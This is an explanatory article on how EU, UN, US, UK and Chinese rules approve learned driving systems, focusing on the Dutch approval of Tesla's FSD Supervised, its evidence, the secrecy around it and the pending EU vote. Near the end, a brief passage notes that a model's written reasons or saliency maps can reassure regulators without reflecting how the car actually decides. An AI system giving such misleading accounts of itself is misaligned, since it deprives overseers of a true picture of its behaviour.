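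No company appears to have published a measured rate for 2025 or 2026 at which a safety layer overrules a learned planner. The closest thing is a remark by NVIDIA vice president Sarah Tariq, reported by RoboHorizon, that the car usually chooses the AI's path, which could mean 60% of the time or 99.99%. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles* examined reported disengagements, in which a test car leaves self-driving mode, and found that human test drivers, not the cars' systems, initiated most of them. Some of those drivers may have been overcautious, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a car will detect its own mistakes before the driver does.

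Some faults never trigger a distance rule. A policy that stays stopped after the light turns green keeps a safe distance from everything ahead of it. A policy that brakes only because the car in front brakes also passes, until it reaches a red light with no car ahead. Engineers can add rules for progress and traffic lights, or a monitor that compares the model's written reasons with its path, but they have to anticipate each fault.

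An auditor could test the checker separately from the policy. In simulation, they could replace the policy's plans with dangerous ones, such as driving at 12 metres per second towards a stationary queue, and count how many the checker rejects. They could then hide the queue from one sensor at a time to find out when the policy and the checker fail together. For road tests, they could ask the manufacturer to log every rejected plan and the rule it broke.

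## What do approval authorities examine before a learned driving system is sold?

An outside auditor can only ask a manufacturer for logs of rejected plans, but an authority whose permission the manufacturer needs can require them. In the European Union, national authorities use type approval to decide whether a system can go on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use, as RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains in a comparison of the two approaches.

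No US federal standard sets a minimum for how well an automated system must drive, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not review driving tests before a system is sold. It can investigate afterwards, order a recall and require reports of certain crashes. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. The car must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, and a company must be responsible for how it drives. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. China also requires approval before sale. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, which drive themselves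 under narrow conditions.

| Rules | What the manufacturer submits | Who tests before sale | Network internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | Operating limits, safety concept, test and simulation results | Manufacturer and authority | Design description only |
| UN Regulation 171 (driver assistance) | Design documents, safety analysis, driver monitoring | Manufacturer and authority | Design description only |
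| UN rules for automated driving | Safety case, safety management records, test results | Manufacturer and authority | Design description only |
| US federal rules | Nothing specific to automated driving | Manufacturer | Nothing |
| UK Act | Evidence of safe and legal driving | Depends on further regulations | Depends on further regulations |
| China | Test reports and a safety assessment | Manufacturer and accredited laboratories | No known test |

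### European and UN rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets the EU's rules for cars without a driver. A manufacturer has to state where and when the system may drive, such as on certain streets in dry weather, and explain how the system stays safe there. The manufacturer also submits results for a set of traffic scenarios and, if some of them come from simulation, has to show that the simulator is credible. The authority, or a testing body it appoints, audits the manufacturer's safety management and repeats some of the tests on a track and on the road.

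The regulation suggests a target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence, according to the formula for death-free miles. That would take a thousand cars driving day and night more than three years. No manufacturer can do this before release, so manufacturers have to use argument and simulation as well as driving to show that a system meets the target.

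These rules apply to small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 cars of each type a year. *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026) reports that an amendment has begun to lift the limit for automated valet parking. The Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, is preparing for approvals without a limit on the number of vehicles from around 2027.

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises. The manufacturer documents the design and the safety analysis, and the authority checks both and tests the car on a track and on public roads. Much of the regulation concerns how the car checks that the driver is paying attention, when it prompts the driver to hold the wheel, and which manoeuvres it may start by itself. After approval, the manufacturer must report on the system's safety in use.

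A separate UN regulation will cover automated driving without supervision. The UN planned to adopt it in June 2026 and bring it into force around January 2027. The regulation requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring after sale.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it largely leaves vehicle requirements to the type-approval rules. *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls the result relatively patchwork, since national laws still differ on where self-driving cars may drive. None of these rules requires a manufacturer to show which cues its network relies on. An authority could ask about this when it examines the safety analysis, but it has no prescribed method or pass mark.

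### Safety cases and standards

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It splits that broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported by evidence.

In the red-light example, the broad claim might be that the car stops at red lights wherever it is allowed to drive. Two narrower claims are that the cameras recognise the lights at night and in low sun, and that the planner brakes for a red light when no other car has stopped. The second needs tests at empty junctions, but if the manufacturer never states it separately, the safety case can look complete without those tests.

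UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists many topics that a safety case should address but sets no required test mileage or pass mark. An assessor has to judge whether the case's argument is sound.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a policy running a red light because it learned to follow the car ahead. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and it aims to reduce the number that are both hazardous and unknown. Nobody can count these situations, so developers have to argue that few remain by showing how they searched for them.

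ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data and monitoring after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before a topic is ready for a full standard. An assessor who follows it has good reason to ask how many training examples show a red light at an empty junction. But none of the three standards prescribes a test to determine which cue the finished network uses.

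### Tesla's application

RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, on 10 April 2026. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

Tesla's system did not fit Regulation 171, so the company needed permission for particular behaviour that the regulation forbids. In *Article 39*, its evidence file for European regulators, Tesla writes that the network learns behaviours that "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and calls this approach incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". That overstates the conflict, because a rule such as a limit on sideways acceleration can apply to any car, however its software works.

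It asked for five exemptions. The car would start manoeuvres such as lane changes without asking for hands on the wheel, first on motorways and then on other roads, as long as a camera could monitor the driver. It could start them even if the monitoring had just warned the driver. It could also corner harder than the regulation allows and, to keep up with traffic, exceed the speed limit it had detected.

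Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows at least equivalent safety. One country's authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own territory, and other countries may recognise it. For approval across the EU, the member states vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The European Transport Safety Council points out in a letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), that a yes vote would also require the Commission to propose changes to the general rules under Article 40. A decision about one product would therefore shape the rules for every other manufacturer.

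### Tesla's evidence

Most of Tesla's figures come from North America, where owners drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with the system, depending on the type of road, than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla says it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the drive. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy, so the file describes the results as associations rather than causal estimates.

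There is much less evidence from Europe. Tesla's engineering fleet drove 993,940 miles with the system, or 793,000 according to another passage in the file, and had no collisions "due to FSD performance". Trained drivers supervised every mile. With no collisions in a million miles, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million at 95% confidence. According to Tesla's table, its trained operators drove another 1.95 million miles manually in Europe without a collision, so the clean record doesn't distinguish the system from a careful professional driver.

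The most informative part of the file covers fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla drove them 611 times in 2025 and says it had not trained the system on them. Each traffic light, roundabout or other feature counted as a test. The car failed a test if the safety driver had to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation.

| Feature | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
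|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 2.5% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 7.1% |
| Bus lane to avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 7.1% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 1.1% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 0.3% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 1.0% |

The 99% pass rate still meant about 3.7 failures per run, and each run took roughly an hour. There may have been fewer takeovers than failures, because one takeover at a junction with traffic lights could count as two failures. Tesla reports no safety-critical events, but the trained driver stepped in whenever it seemed necessary, so this result reflects the car and driver together.

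The table also doesn't distinguish a car that was about to run a red light from one that stayed stopped when the light turned green, and it doesn't show how often another car had already stopped at the light. An authority would need both pieces of information to judge whether the policy responds to the light itself.

Tesla's confidence intervals treat every test as independent, although the car encountered the same few hundred traffic lights repeatedly. In what appear to be the daytime results for one city, it failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests, compared with none of 366 in two other cities. This clustering suggests that particular places cause the failures. More laps of the same routes would therefore be weak evidence of how the car performs on streets it has never driven.

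Seven outside traffic-safety researchers have also criticised the European evidence, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They found the European mileage too small for comparing crash rates, so Tesla had used substitutes such as hard braking, honking and indicator use. The researchers consider hard braking a better sign of danger than honking, but say nobody has firmly established how it relates to crashes. They also object that Tesla compared professional drivers using the system with ordinary owners driving manually. All seven said the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

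### What RDW examined

RDW reports in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it carried out more than 1,000 test runs itself and spent more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. The assessment took over 18 months. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it, and its data experts checked how Tesla had collected and analysed the figures.

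This is a substantial examination, much more than US law requires before a sale. But a thousand runs can easily miss a fault that shows up, on average, in one run out of a thousand. RDW doesn't say which situations it tested, how often the car failed or what result would have led it to refuse approval. It also doesn't mention examining the network itself.

RDW's statements about Tesla's data are hard to reconcile. Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that RDW told Reuters in June it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla, but RDW's own explanation refers to "the Tesla data used by the RDW". RDW may have meant that it set aside Tesla's American crash statistics and used the European test data, but it hasn't published enough to confirm this.

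RDW has also made its conclusion more modest. In April, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of the system's strict driver monitoring. By June, it called the system "at least as safe". Both claims are about a car with a monitored driver, so they don't show how well the policy would drive alone.

RDW raised the reporting requirement from once a year to once a month. It said that by mid-June nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". Sterling reports that Tesla counted three collisions on smaller roads over nearly the same distance. RDW may not have considered these collisions relevant, but nobody can check that without a definition of the term.

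### What stays confidential

RDW will not explain publicly how it judged the system safe, saying this would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*). Emails show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. In April 2025, Tesla sought confirmation that RDW would "never" release documents about the system, according to a Chinese report on the emails (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密*). RDW says the decision to withhold the information was its own. Six other European regulators, including those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to publish test data.

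The secrecy matters more because other countries rely heavily on the Dutch assessment. Reuters also found that Tesla repeatedly tried to scale back RDW's examination and had some success in setting its terms. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, adds that the company objected to a bill of €365,000. Five experts on vehicle regulation told Reuters that the friendly tone of RDW's replies made them doubt its impartiality. According to Claims Journal, RDW responded that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and doesn't compromise its independence. That is true of any type approval, but publishing the test methods would be the simplest way to show that RDW remained independent in this case.

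An authority could publish its scenarios, pass criteria and results without revealing how the network works. Tesla has put its own pass and failure counts on the web, so RDW hardly needs to keep its equivalent figures secret. Some secrecy is justified, because details of a network's design or training data could help a competitor, and manufacturers may be less open with an authority that publishes everything it receives.

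### Objections from the European Transport Safety Council

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked for evidence that the system makes driving safer than the emergency braking and lane-keeping functions that EU law already requires. ETSC had found no convincing evidence of this for assisted driving in general. RDW's comparison with other driver-assistance systems doesn't answer the question, since possibly none of them adds to safety.

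ETSC also pointed to two NHTSA investigations of the American version of the software, one into traffic violations such as ignoring red lights and the other into failures to warn the driver when glare or something else impairs the cameras. RDW's general answer is that the European and American versions are too different to compare. This weakens Tesla's argument as well as ETSC's, because if American findings don't apply to the European software, the nearly 2 billion American miles in Tesla's file don't either.

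The third objection is that drivers may come to trust the system too much. ETSC's letter to transport ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), cites the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which linked overreliance on assisted driving to two fatal crashes. ETSC wants evidence from months of ordinary use, because drivers pay less attention as a system seems more capable. The Dutch figures from mid-June averaged about 600 kilometres per car, too little for drivers' habits to show.

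Tesla replies in its file that the system should not be judged by its manoeuvres alone, because driver monitoring, warnings and education are part of the design. It reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. But this figure reflects only the inattention that the monitoring detected, and the European version of the monitoring is different. Tesla's argument also means that the system depends on the driver. If trained drivers had to take over several times an hour on difficult city routes, an owner who has stopped watching could miss some of the moments when they need to take over.

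ETSC also objects that the member states decide in private, and that Europe has no counterpart to the NTSB to investigate crashes. ETSC (2026) reports that when Switzerland asked who would analyse problems in countries that recognise the Dutch approval, RDW said it would contact the authorities there and discuss the situation. It also reports that the Danish motoring association FDM had found a serious error in the system's behaviour, although Denmark recognised the approval.

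### Two Teslas that stopped on the freeway

Secrecy after a crash can be as much of an obstacle as secrecy before approval. In October 2025, two drivers of 2020 Tesla Model 3s died after their cars stopped on freeways at night. The first car stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway on 6 October, and a lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry. The second stopped in Mesa, Arizona, shortly after 3 am on 31 October, and a pickup truck struck it from behind.

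In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports that the news site Electrek matched the two crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Both reports list a driver-assistance system as verified to be engaged and the car's speed as zero. Tesla had the crash descriptions, the software version and the system's permitted operating area redacted as confidential business information.

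The planner may have braked for something that wasn't there, or the driver monitoring may have stopped the car. Tesla's European file describes a procedure that slows the car to a complete stop if the driver doesn't respond to warnings. The first problem would require a change to the policy, and the second a change to the rule for stopping in a live lane. The drivers may also have contributed. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell which of these happened, or even whether the cars ran software related to the version that RDW approved.

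NHTSA told Reuters in 2025 that federal law restricts its release of information that companies label confidential, according to Shepardson. The Washington Post has sued for access to crash records. CBT News' *Tesla tries to bury the truth about Autopilot crashes* reports that Tesla opposes this because disclosing software and hardware versions would let competitors assess how well its systems perform. That is true, but without version numbers, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can check whether an update fixed a fault or introduced one.

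### The vote on 15 December

As of 4 December 2026, the member states have not voted on Tesla's assisted-driving system. The committee discussed it at two earlier meetings, and Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that a vote appears on a draft agenda for the first time. Approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in approving the system nationally, but most are small.

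France, previously among the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote for EU-wide approval. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened the driver monitoring, changed the product's name and cut how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission wants further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

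The pressure had effects, and a lower speed makes any mistake less dangerous. The three changes concern a speed cap, a monitoring rule and a name. Regulators can specify and check all of these without looking inside the system, but none requires Tesla to show why the car stops at a red light.

### Regulating what the car does

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Magnus Eriksson (2026) of Lund University argues that European regulators have adapted to systems they cannot fully inspect. His study of Regulation 2022/1426 identifies three changes. The rules limit where a system may drive, require tests of how the whole system behaves in scenarios instead of how its parts work, and rely more on road tests and monitoring after sale. The last change removes the boundary between testing and use. In his view, the public have become subjects in an expanding laboratory, and type approval never resolves the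 uncertainties. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are on the road.

Eriksson writes about fully automated vehicles, but much of this fits the Tesla approval. RDW increased reporting to once a month because it expected to learn more after release. The main difference is that Tesla's system has a driver, who is both a safeguard and a subject of the experiment. People walking or cycling nearby are also subjects, without having been asked.

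There is still a good case for regulating behaviour, because a pedestrian's safety depends on what the car does, whatever its network computed. Rules about behaviour also apply equally to hand-written software, end-to-end networks and future designs. In slides on type approval and software, Habibovic argues that detailed rules about a vehicle's design leave too little room for innovation, and favours rules about its behaviour.

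A legal requirement to explain the network could do harm today. A manufacturer could submit convincing saliency maps that barely depend on what the network has learned, or written reasons from the model that have little influence on the path it chooses. These would reassure the authority without improving its understanding of how the car behaves, for example at an empty junction. Some monitoring on public roads is unavoidable, since even a long test programme will miss rare events.

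Habibovic notes that an AI system's success in a few cases doesn't show how it will work in others. Tests of behaviour don't remove this problem, but an authority can reduce it by including scenarios in which the cues the system probably relies on call for different actions, keeping some scenarios secret from the manufacturer until the test, and repeating the tests after each major retraining.

It could also limit how many cars use the system at first. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer of driverless passenger cars could sell at most 1,500 of a type in a year. Tesla's system was in nearly 40,000 Dutch cars about two months after approval, because the rules rely on the driver to catch its mistakes. If drivers don't catch them reliably, thousands of cars will already be running the software when the monthly reports begin to show the problem.
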